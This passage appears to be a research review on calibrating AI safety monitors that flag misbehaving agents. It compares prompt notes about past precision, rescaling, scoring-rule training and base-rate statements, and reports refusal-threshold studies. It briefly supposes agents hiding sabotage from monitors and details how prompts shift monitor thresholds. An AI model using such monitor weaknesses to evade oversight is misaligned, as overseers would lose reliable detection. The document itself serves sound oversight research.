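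This is an inference from small models that answered quiz questions, and none of these experiments tested a monitor. A larger model might use a note to reconsider its evidence. But Miao and Ungar's comparison with SteerConf, a method that combines a model's ratings under cautious and confident prompts, gives reason to be careful about relying on prompts. SteerConf reduced calibration error from 0.351 to 0.243 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.195 in Qwen, but their Brier scores got worse, rising from 0.159 to 0.201 and from 0.167 to 0.259. The ratings became more accurate on average but probably matched the individual questions less well. In Llama, both measures got worse.

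A prompt can also damage discrimination just by making a monitor use fewer numbers. The monitor in the first example rated 1,000 transcripts at 90%, 50% or 10%, with an AUROC of 0.825. Suppose a note leads it to rate the 50% group at 10% as well. Calibration improves, because only 10% of that group is bad. But the 30 bad transcripts in the group now have the same rating as the 540 harmless ones already rated 10%, and AUROC falls to 0.75.

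### Rescaling outside the model

Operators who have reviewers' verdicts can correct a monitor's probabilities without changing its prompt. *Platt scaling* puts each stated probability p through an S-shaped curve:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(Ap + B))

Past outcomes determine A and B. *Isotonic regression* replaces the curve with steps that never go down. Neither method can rank a lower-rated case above a higher-rated one, so discrimination barely changes, though isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly by giving neighbouring cases the same probability.

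Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, compared both methods with their own *Beta-Bernoulli calibrator*, a language model with a billion parameters that reads the question and the first model's forecast. It produces a range of plausible probabilities and uses their average as the corrected forecast. Its training data included human forecasts and actual outcomes. Because it reads the question, it can raise one forecast and lower another that started at the same number.

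They fitted all three methods to questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, then tested them on later questions from those sites and on questions from a third, Kalshi. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B's forecasts.

| Method | Calibration error, same sites | AUROC, same sites | Calibration error, Kalshi | AUROC, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.111 | 0.661 | 0.097 | 0.651 |
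| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.661 | 0.148 | 0.651 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.662 | 0.141 | 0.651 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.046 | 0.686 | 0.059 | 0.658 |

On familiar sites, isotonic regression removed most of the calibration error but did not improve ranking. A pessimist would expect the same result from a note telling the monitor its past precision. Isotonic regression, however, uses a known formula that operators can inspect and reverse. The calibrator improved both calibration and ranking, though its gain in AUROC was small.

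On Kalshi, the two simple methods made calibration worse than leaving the forecasts uncorrected. The same could happen when operators start using a monitor on a new kind of agent. Operators also need verdicts on cases the monitor did not flag. If reviewers check only flagged cases, their verdicts can show how accurate a stated 90% is, but not a stated 10%. Operators who later want to lower the threshold will also have no data on the additional cases it would flag.

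### Training with scoring rules

Another option is to train the model to state better probabilities using a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a forecaster the best expected score when it states its true probability. One example is the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 95% gives 0.27.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Brier score to models that write their confidence as text. When a model is about to write a percentage, it assigns a probability to every number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner calculates the Brier score each number would get, averages them using the model's own probabilities, and adjusts the model to reduce the average. The training requires only a record of whether each answer was right, and 2,000 examples were enough.

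In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on about 7,000 questions about news events. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training favours those with better rewards. Each run used a different scoring rule as the reward. The researchers then tested the model on another 965 questions. The lead researchers work for a forecasting company.

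| Model and training | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ConfTuner | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ConfTuner | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B, ConfTuner | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, logarithmic score | 0.110 → 0.043 | 0.725 → 0.741 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Brier score | 0.110 → 0.057 | 0.725 → 0.751 |

Training improved both calibration and discrimination in all five cases, which rescaling with a fixed curve cannot do. But discrimination improved much less in the forecasting model, whose AUROC was already 0.725. ConfTuner's averages also don't show that calibration can improve without discrimination. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, Ministral's calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.18 while its AUROC stayed at 0.51.

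Of the scoring rules Turtel and colleagues tried, the logarithmic score gave the best calibration and the Brier score the best AUROC, but they made only one main run with each rule, so such small differences could be due to chance. Another of their rules puts more weight on errors at low probabilities, where most of a monitor's cases should lie. It reduced calibration error to 0.045, but 28.5% of the test events happened, so this is weak evidence about how the rule would perform on misbehaviour that occurs in one transcript out of 200.

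In the experiment closest to monitoring, Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers. Llama's ratings had a calibration error of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers. A small trained model can therefore judge a stronger model's answers slightly better than the stronger model does, but an AUROC of 0.628 is still poor.

### Models that rarely state low numbers

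Reinforcement learning has a particular weakness here because it learns only from the confidence values a model happens to state. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls the distribution of these values before training the *confidence prior*. In three small open models, fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 50%, and the values clustered at a few high numbers even when the answers were wrong.

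They proved that such clustering slows learning. In a simplified model of the training, the push toward a given number is

push = probability of stating the number × (its expected reward − the average reward)

A model that almost never states the right confidence gets very little help from training in learning to state it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, but states 95% confidence in 99 cases out of 100 and 30% in the other. If the reward is the Brier score, the push toward 30% is about 0.004. If the model stated each number half the time, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong.

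Wang and colleagues address the problem by training the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence before reinforcement learning begins. The target confidence for each response is the average of the share of attempts at that question that succeeded and a score for the response itself, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average results on mathematics, which it was trained on, and on other subjects.

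| Training | Calibration error, maths | AUROC, maths | Calibration error, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Preparatory examples only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Both | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Outside mathematics, training on the preparatory examples alone nearly halved calibration error but worsened discrimination. The model had learned to state lower confidence, but not which answers on these subjects were more likely to be wrong. Reinforcement learning improved both measures, and combining it with the preparation worked best. Wang and colleagues also say that without the preparation, AUROC failed to rise during reinforcement learning and the model only moved between a few high numbers. But in the final tests, that model's AUROC was higher than the untrained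 model's on both sets of subjects, which does not fit their description well.

Cacioli's attempt to train Gemma shows why examples of low confidence matter. Cacioli first trained the model, as planned, to state how often it got each question right in ten tries, using only questions it usually got right. Nearly every example therefore had a target of about 95%, and AUROC, which measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When Cacioli added questions the model usually got wrong, AUROC rose to 0.774. This second attempt was not part of the original plan and needs replication. It also lowered trivia accuracy by 7.5 points, and the model then stated almost nothing but 5% and 95%. It was underconfident at 5%, where 22% of its answers were right, and overconfident at 95%, where 77% were right.

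Before writing a precision note, operators can check whether the monitor's ratings cluster by having it rate a few hundred transcripts and counting the different probabilities it uses. If almost every flag is rated 90% or 95%, a note that lowers them all to 10% would greatly improve calibration but would not help reviewers decide which flags to open first.

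## Experiments that showed language models their own record

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given a monitor or a judge (a language model that grades other models' work) its own past precision. Two studies come close. In one condition, Yang and colleagues put examples of harmless and bad cases in their monitors' prompts, labelled with the correct verdicts rather than the monitors' own past verdicts. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) prompts a model with a list of another, named model's past answers, each marked right or wrong, and asks for a calibrated probability that a new answer is right. The prompted model acts as a judge, but the record it sees is that of the model being judged.

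Other experiments have shown models a record of their own answers or decisions. Those that measured calibration and discrimination separately are the best available evidence on how a monitor might respond to a precision note.

### A game that scores confidence

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, had four models play a 50-question game before taking a test. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, such as what happens to people who swallow watermelon seeds. For each question, the model chose one of four answers and stated a confidence c between 25%, a pure guess, and 99%. It then received a logarithmic score:

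score if right = 30 × log₂(4c)

score if wrong = 30 × log₂(4(1 − c) / 3)

An answer given with 25% confidence scores zero whether it is right or wrong. At 90%, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns 5 points more, but a wrong one loses 187. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model's expected score is highest when it states its true chance of being right. For example, a model with a 65% chance of being right would on average gain about 15 points by stating 65%, gain 11 by stating 83%, and lose 27 by stating 99%.

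The researchers then turned the game into a text replay and put it before every test question. For each round, the replay lists the model's answer, its confidence, the correct answer and the score. It also gives the running accuracy, the running average confidence and a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." In one sample replay, Llama 3.1 8B was right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 83%. The replay leaves out the questions and gives answers only as letters, so it doesn't show which topics the model got wrong.

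The prompt also told the model to study this feedback, adjust its confidence if it had been too high or too low, and finally think step by step. The test questions came from three other sets: MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Each model answered 500 questions from each set, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure five times.

### What the record changed

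The paper's headline result is a 58% reduction in average calibration error. But the full method combines the record with step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning alone accounts for about four fifths of the reduction. Fang and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together:

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
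| Record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

Reasoning improved calibration partly by making more answers correct. On school mathematics, it raised Llama's accuracy from 13% to 85%, so confidence that had been far too high became reasonable.

The last two rows show the effect of the record most clearly. When the researchers added it to step-by-step reasoning, calibration error fell from 0.166 to 0.130, but AUROC also fell, from 0.692 to 0.677. The next table shows the effect of adding the record to each model's prompt.

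| Model | Calibration error, no reasoning prompt | AUROC, no reasoning prompt | Calibration error, reasoning prompt | AUROC, reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.534 → 0.474 | 0.565 → 0.606 | 0.231 → 0.176 | 0.656 → 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.452 → 0.412 | 0.558 → 0.651 | 0.151 → 0.118 | 0.663 → 0.672 |
| o3-mini | 0.101 → 0.080 | 0.720 → 0.684 | 0.105 → 0.087 | 0.712 → 0.684 |
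| gpt-oss-20B | 0.159 → 0.149 | 0.721 → 0.692 | 0.179 → 0.139 | 0.736 → 0.701 |

With the reasoning prompt, the record reduced calibration error in all 12 combinations of model and question set. AUROC rose in 4 of them and fell in 8, but many of these changes were no larger than the variation between repeats. The record may not have harmed discrimination, but it did not improve it overall. Fang and colleagues say their method targets calibration and call its small disadvantage in AUROC "by design".

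Without the reasoning prompt, the record raised AUROC for Llama and Gemma on all three question sets and lowered it for o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B on all three. Llama and Gemma had started close to chance, perhaps because they gave nearly every answer the same high confidence, and seeing many different numbers in the record may have led them to vary it. When Llama and Gemma reasoned step by step, the record hardly changed their AUROC. The two OpenAI models were trained to reason before answering and already discriminated better. Operators will probably choose monitors that reason too, so the results for these two models are likely to be the better guide.

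A record from a different kind of task can also worsen a model's calibration. On school mathematics, gpt-oss-20B got about 94% of answers right and was already very well calibrated. After it saw its results on the misconception questions, its calibration error rose from 0.011 to 0.049. An accurate precision figure could do similar harm if reviewers calculated it from a different kind of agent.

### How much of the record the models used

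Fang and colleagues varied the length of the game for Llama and Gemma on two of the question sets, with the reasoning prompt in place. Averaged over the four combinations of model and question set, calibration error was 0.177 after 10 questions, 0.178 after 50 and 0.198 after 100, and AUROC was 0.634, 0.664 and 0.652. Ten questions measure ability only roughly, since a model that is right 65% of the time will get between 5 and 8 out of 10 right in about four games out of five. If the models had been using their exact results, the longer records should have improved calibration more. In people, too, most of the benefit of feedback on performance came early.

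The researchers also replaced the logarithmic score with a linear one, in which a right answer earns c − 25% and a wrong answer loses the same amount. They call this rule strictly proper, but it is not. With a probability q of being right, the expected score is

(2q − 1) × (c − 0.25)

Under the linear rule, a model's expected score rises with its stated confidence, c, whenever its chance of being right, q, is above 50%, so a model with a 65% chance of being right would do best by claiming 99%. Average calibration error was 0.190 with this rule, hardly worse than the 0.178 with the logarithmic rule, although it should have made the models badly overconfident if they had been trying to maximise their scores.

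The models were probably responding to simpler parts of the prompt, such as being told that they were overconfident and should adjust. If so, one sentence might lower their confidence about as well as 50 rounds of results. Fang and colleagues preferred a full replay to a single statistic because it shows whether a model's errors came from a few very confident answers or from many moderately confident ones. Their experiments on length and scoring don't show whether the models used that detail.

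### Contracts with a penalty for failure

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. An accepted contract earned $1 if the program passed its tests and lost $1 if it failed. All earlier contracts, programs and results stayed in the model's context.

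The researchers built the series from 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every one had failed. Each series had nine contracts, and the researchers used each of the 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable contracts once. Half of the contracts were therefore solvable, and a model's past results didn't help predict whether the next one would be. A model would earn nothing on average if it accepted every contract or declined every one. If it accepted only the contracts it could solve, it would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

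A model learned a contract's outcome only if it accepted the contract, so its record never showed which contracts it had been wrong to decline. A monitor's record has a similar gap, because reviewers usually learn the truth only about the cases it flags. Accepting a contract is like raising a flag, and the share of accepted contracts that succeed is like precision.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to be selective, accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. But its AUROC did not improve, and its estimates of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 improved its AUROC slightly but kept accepting nearly as many contracts and made almost no profit. Profits rose most for the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. Between the first contract and the ninth, AUROC improved somewhat for most models but got worse for several smaller ones. All the models remained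 overconfident, with average estimates of success above 50%.

Barkan and colleagues attribute the higher profits mainly to accepting fewer contracts. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model accepts 95 of 100 solvable contracts and 85 of 100 unsolvable ones, for a profit of $10. If it raised its threshold until it accepted half of all contracts, it would accept about 62 solvable and 38 unsolvable ones under the equal-width bell-curve model, for a profit of $24. Precision would rise from 53% to 62%, but recall would fall by a third and d′ would stay at 0.6. The lower recall was worth accepting because declining a solvable contract lost only a dollar of earnings. In monitoring, however, missing an AI agent's sabotage could do far more harm than a false alarm.

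The models' decisions closely followed their stated probabilities, and each model accepted contracts above some threshold. Anyone who cared only about expected profit would accept at any probability over 50%. The models' thresholds were higher, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. A threshold of 80% would mean that losing a dollar mattered four times as much as gaining one. Alternatively, the models may have partly allowed for their own overconfidence, treating a stated 80% as roughly an even chance. In either case, a small drop in stated confidence can cause a large drop in acceptances if many estimates lie just above the threshold. Operators who add a precision note should therefore track a monitor's flags as well as its probabilities.

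The system prompt told the models that past failures were a sign of overconfidence and that they should be more judicious. A precision note without this advice might have less effect. The AUROC figures also combine estimates made after the models had seen different records. A model might give an easy contract 60% after a run of failures and a hard one 70% after a run of successes, even if it would have ranked the two correctly after the same results. This would lower the measured AUROC and could hide a modest improvement in discrimination.

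The models also had to give their estimates without reasoning first, because otherwise they could have solved the task before predicting whether they would succeed. A monitor allowed to reason first might make better use of its record.

### Feedback that removed a bias

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models feedback after every answer. The models first worked through pairs of words in which either the user supplied the second word or the model made it up. Later, the models had to say where each second word had come from.

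Without feedback, the models tended to answer "the user". They correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. With feedback, they correctly attributed 57% of each. Average accuracy across the two kinds of word was about 57% with or without feedback. If an answer of "the user" counts as a flag, feedback lowered recall from 76% to 57% and the false-alarm rate from 62% to 43%, much as a stricter threshold would.

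The averages hide large differences between models. Some became more accurate, while Gemma 3 12B began to give systematically reversed answers. Feedback also weakened the link between confidence and correctness overall, though the researchers could calculate this link in fewer than half of the cases because accuracy or confidence did not vary in the others. Feedback on each answer contains much more information than a precision note, but it did not reliably help these models tell the two sources apart.

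### Whether models learn from experience as people do

People can also learn about their ability just by doing a task. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots on three tasks: recognising rough sketches, answering trivia and answering questions about an unnamed university. Both groups first received feedback on a few practice items and predicted their scores. They then did the main task without feedback and estimated how many answers they had got right. The table gives the average prediction, the average estimate afterwards and, in brackets, the actual score.

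| Participants | 20 sketches | 22 trivia questions | 30 university questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 → 12.9 (12.4) | 11.2 → 9.7 (11.5) | 18.0 → 16.7 (15.5) |
| ChatGPT | 13.2 → 16.1 (12.5) | 17.1 → 17.2 (13.8) | 22.7 → 22.9 (16.3) |
| Gemini | 10.0 → 14.4 (0.9) | 14.8 → 16.5 (9.8) | 17.8 → 20.2 (16.7) |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 14.1 → 15.1 (16.2) | 18.9 → 20.3 (19.3) |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 14.8 → 13.7 (13.2) | 18.0 → 17.5 (14.1) |

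Cash and colleagues conclude that people generally learn from experience and that most of the models did not, with Haiku as an exception. The table also fits a simpler explanation, that some of the apparent learning may have been a general tendency to become more or less confident after a task. People and Haiku lowered their estimates every time, while the other three models raised theirs every time. Sonnet's increase helped on the trivia questions, where it had been underconfident, but made it overconfident on the university questions. People's predictions for the trivia questions were about right, and afterwards they became too pessimistic.

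Gemini's results on the sketches suggest that a short record may not correct a model's overconfidence. Just after seeing the correct answers to five practice sketches, Gemini predicted that it would get half of the next 20 right. It had probably failed on nearly all five, since it later recognised fewer than one in 20. The models tested dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may respond better. The main rounds also gave no feedback, so the study mostly tested whether models could notice how well they were doing, which a precision note would state directly.

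### A record chosen for each case

Better discrimination is more plausible if the record differs from case to case. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) stored models' past attempts at tasks, including their stated confidence and whether they had succeeded. The model also wrote a lesson from each result. In one illustrative case, an agent ordering groceries states 90% confidence after every step returns a success message, but the delivery is booked for the wrong day. The lesson is to be more cautious when success messages are the only evidence.

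When a model finishes a new task, XCONF finds the 50 most similar past attempts in which the model had similar confidence and calculates their success rate. It then shows the model these attempts and their lessons, and asks it to identify any recurring mistake and state its confidence again. The final estimate is the average of the success rate and the model's revised confidence.

The experiments covered four models and nine benchmarks. In 23 of 24 comparisons, XCONF's AUROC matched or beat that of a standard method that has the model answer each question ten times and measures how often the answers agree. XCONF's calibration error was also much lower. This is the strongest evidence here that a model's record can help separate its good answers from its bad ones.

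But it doesn't show that reading the record improved the model's judgement. Half of the final estimate is a success rate that ordinary code calculates for each task, and that rate could improve the ranking by itself. The lessons also describe the causes of past failures, so they are closer to advice such as "backup scripts often read password files" than to a precision figure.

Operators could build something similar from a monitor's past flags and reviewers' verdicts. Zhang and colleagues found that records from another model usually worked nearly as well, except where the two models made different mistakes, so a new monitor might be able to start with its predecessor's record. Rare misbehaviour would be a bigger obstacle, because if one transcript in 200 is bad, 50 random transcripts will include none 78% of the time. Choosing transcripts similar to the one being judged would help with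 suspicious cases, but only if the collection already held enough confirmed examples of misbehaviour.

### From a model's own answers to rare misbehaviour

All of these records contain more information than a precision note. Fang and colleagues' replay includes the model's stated confidence (83%) as well as its accuracy (65%). A note that reads "9% of your past flags were correct" omits how confident the monitor was in those flags. If the monitor rated most of them at 10%, it was well calibrated and has no reason to lower its probabilities. Adding the average stated probability to the note would be easy and would fix this.

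The records also describe how well models did their own tasks. A model that fails half of its programming tasks can reasonably conclude that it is less capable than it thought. A monitor's low precision, however, may only reflect how rare misbehaviour is, and a monitor that treated it as a measure of its skill might start to doubt sound judgements.

Rare events also require larger corrections. A monitor may need to lower a typical rating from 60% to 5%, which is a much bigger change than most of these models made. The contracts were solvable half of the time, and models that had seen their own failures still gave average estimates above 50%. The test prompt in *REHEARSE* asked for a confidence between 10% and 99%, which leaves out the low probabilities that a monitor mostly needs.

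*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) did achieve a correction of that size, but by training the model on outcomes instead of describing them in a prompt. The model, a 7-billion-parameter agent that played text-based games, succeeded at 5.7% of steps. Its average stated confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the training reward. The paper attributes much of the improvement in calibration error and Brier score to the agent learning the base rate, so it uses other measures, including AUROC, as evidence of discrimination. Early in the games, AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10 with the four calibration rewards, compared with 0.02 for a version trained only to use the right output format.

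## What stated base rates and instructions change in a model's judgments

A monitor told that 9% of its past flags were correct could treat the statement as a fact about the world or as a request. As a fact, it suggests that misbehaviour is rare. If the monitor assumes values for its recall and false-alarm rate, it can calculate the base rate from its precision. For example, if it assumes that it catches 90% of bad cases and flags 10% of harmless ones, a precision of 9% implies that about 1% of all cases are bad. If it assumes 60% and 20% instead, the implied base rate is about 3%.

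Read as a request, a line stating the monitor's past precision means "flag less" or "be more careful", since operators have little other reason to write it. A monitor that responded only to this implied complaint might treat 2% and 30% alike, while one that used the figure as a base rate would respond more strongly to 2%. Researchers have studied stated base rates and instructions separately, and both mainly move the threshold for flagging, by an amount that is hard to predict.

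### Telling a model how common something is

People often give base rates too little weight. Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 prediction studies are among the classic demonstrations, though *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) notes that later researchers have disputed how general the error is. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) measured how a stated base rate affects a model's threshold and its discrimination. Six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Laubrock tested a pretrained version of each model, which had only learned to continue text, and a post-trained version, which its developers had turned into an assistant. One sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI texts in the study, either 20% or 80%. Each text got a graded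 score from the probabilities the model assigned to the words for "AI" and "human".

In 24 of the 72 comparisons, the threshold did not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. In 14 comparisons, the answers were mixed enough under every prompt for the threshold to move freely, and it moved reliably in all 14, but d′ changed reliably in only 3. Across all 72, d′ changed reliably in 28, rising in some and falling in others. A stated base rate can therefore change how the model ranks cases, but these results give no evidence that it tends to improve the ranking.

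These models were poor at telling AI texts from human ones. Many had a d′ near zero, and some had a negative d′, which means they rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A monitor that already separates bad cases from harmless ones fairly well might respond differently.

### Too little weight and too much

Laubrock also compared each shift with the one an ideal observer would make. The scores were log-odds in *nats*, the unit of the natural logarithm. Adding one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Raising the stated base rate from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, and the natural logarithm of 16 is 2.77. An ideal observer would therefore raise the log-odds of every text by 2.77 nats.

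| | Shift in log-odds (nats) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 2.77 | 16 |
| Six pretrained models | 0.18 to 1.40 | 1.2 to 4 |
| Five of the six post-trained models | 3.67 to 10.93 | 39 to about 56,000 |
| The other post-trained model, OLMo 3 Think | 1.21 | 3.4 |

The pretrained models gave the base rate too little weight, and most of the post-trained ones gave it too much. The second error matters more here because operators would use a post-trained model as a monitor. Suppose a monitor rates a transcript at 60%, assuming half of all transcripts are bad, and is then told that only 10% are. The correct adjustment divides the odds by nine and gives 14%. A monitor that changed its log-odds by twice the correct amount would divide the odds by 81 and give 2%. If its operators reviewed only transcripts rated above 10%, they would miss one they should have reviewed.

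Part of this overweighting may reflect a general tendency toward extreme scores. The post-trained models' scores also varied far more from text to text than the pretrained models' scores. In standard deviations of that variation, the base rate moved the pretrained models' scores by 0.9 to 3.3 and the post-trained models' scores by 2.0 to 5.3. The difference between the two groups is much smaller on this scale than in nats.

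The size of the shift also depended on wording. Giving the same information with the share of human texts first reduced the shift from 10.65 nats to 5.61 in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, and from 5.39 to 4.37 in OLMo 2. "9% of your flags were correct" and "91% of your flags were wrong" might likewise have quite different effects on a monitor. *CogBias* also cites evidence that both people and language models neglect base rates less when they see counts, such as 48 out of 605, but a format that adds weight to the base rate could increase the error of a model that already overweights it.

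The pretrained models shifted their judgments of every text by nearly the same amount, as an ideal observer would. The post-trained models' shifts varied considerably between texts, with a standard deviation of up to 3.14 nats. Uneven shifts can change the ranking of the texts and so raise or lower AUROC.

### An auditor told to expect clean work

*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a precision note, and its result seems at first to contradict all this. Models audited backtests, which are simulations of how a trading strategy would have performed in the past. Each of the 48 flawed backtests had a clean twin that differed in one detail of method. On the code versions, with a prompt that listed eight types of flaw, DeepSeek V4 Flash caught all 48 flawed backtests and wrongly flagged 10 of the 48 clean ones. When also told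 that clean cases were common, the model still caught all 48 and flagged none of the clean ones.

This was a real improvement for anyone using the auditor, but it doesn't show that the auditor got better at telling flawed cases from clean ones, because recall was perfect both times. The usual formula, with a small correction for perfect scores, gives a d′ of 3.1 before the warning and 4.6 after it. But if d′ had been 4.6 all along, a threshold low enough to flag 21% of clean cases would still have caught more than 99.9% of flawed ones. Raising that threshold would have removed almost all the false alarms while missing almost no flawed cases. That depends on the flawed cases being obvious, and an AI agent that hides its misbehaviour would be harder to catch.

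Given the same prompt, including the warning, GPT-4o mini still flagged 38 of the 48 clean backtests. DeepSeek's errors also varied with the role the prompt assigned. It made no false alarms as an "auditor", 5 as a "skeptical reviewer" and 6 as a "risk manager". It missed flaws only as a risk manager (2 of 48). These counts are small, but they suggest that urging suspicion elsewhere in the prompt could partly cancel the effect of a note about false alarms.

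The list of flaws made a bigger difference than the warning. Without the list, DeepSeek found only 35 of the 48 flawed backtests and wrongly flagged 45 of the 48 clean ones. Some of the gain may have come from giving the model the labels that the automatic scorer checked for. Still, a change of threshold alone could not have reduced both false alarms and misses, and both fell.

### Instructions and the willingness to refuse

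Research on refusals has tested instructions to be careful on a larger scale. A chatbot refusing a harmful request is like a monitor flagging a bad case, and refusing a harmless request is like a false alarm. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. One kind told the model to prioritize refusing harmful requests, another to answer directly where possible, and others to ask about unclear intentions or to rely on evidence. Each kind came in three levels of detail.

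They measured the prompts' influence with *partial eta squared*, the share of variation a factor explains once the variation explained by the other factors is excluded.

| Factor and sample | Threshold (c) | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of prompt, all 13 models | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Kind of prompt, ten open models on 850 requests | 0.360 | 0.063 |
| Kind of prompt, all 13 models on the same 28 requests | 0.215 | 0.060 |
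| Degree of detail, all 13 models | 0.188 | 0.014 |

Every model refused more readily under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts. The average c was 0.30 under the refusal prompts and 0.55 under the answering prompts. At a d′ of 2.4, roughly the average, a model would refuse 82% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones with a c of 0.30, compared with 74% and 4% with a c of 0.55.

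The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast between threshold and discrimination. Estimates of d′ are noisier than estimates of c, so a real change in d′ explains a smaller share of the variation. In raw units, the largest differences that Gupta and Tanwisuth report between kinds of prompt were similar, at 0.25 in c and 0.21 in d′. But a given change in c affects each error rate about twice as much as the same change in d′, so the prompts still acted mostly through the threshold.

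The d′ results also give little reason to expect that telling a model to think carefully will help. Prompts that told models to rely on evidence had a lower d′ (2.25) than prompts that just told them to answer (2.46), though some of this difference could be due to the scoring, which counted a clarifying question as a failure to refuse. More detailed instructions made models refuse more, with c falling from 0.51 to 0.36, but d′ barely changed (2.36 for the vaguest prompts and 2.41 for the most detailed). Adding advice to a precision note might likewise strengthen its effect on the threshold without raising d′.

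The results are weak evidence about the most capable models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 requests. The 28 requests common to all 13 models included 8 harmful ones, so identifying one more of them raises a model's recall by 12.5 points.

### Whether models use the number

A precision note might affect a monitor even if the monitor doesn't use the figure in it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told small open models to answer a question only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. The main tests covered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

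Changing the threshold itself had little effect. With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but lowered it by 0.8 points. Abstention was already at 91%, which left little room for a rise, but without the line the higher threshold also lowered it, by 5.5 points. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. A monitor that behaved this way might flag less after any complaint about false alarms, whether its stated precision was 5% or 50%.

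Larger models follow stated numbers better. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave models written patient cases and asked, in separate queries, for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a decision. Some decision prompts also said how serious a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary referral, from a hundredth as serious to a hundred times as serious. The researchers then calculated the ratio of seriousness implied by each model's probabilities and decisions.

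GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely, even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted when they could not reason first. Stating the probability threshold directly worked about as well as stating the costs.

The decisions moved broadly along the curve of recall against false alarms implied by the models' own probabilities, as they would if the prompt changed only the threshold. But the models gave those probabilities without seeing any costs, so the experiment could not show whether stating the costs changes how a model ranks cases. The AUROC values of 0.95 to 0.99 in the main analysis also probably rest on only four distinct emergencies, because the 64 emergencies included 16 versions of each written case that varied details such as race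 and sex. With a broader definition that gave 640 emergencies, AUROC was 0.88 to 0.94.

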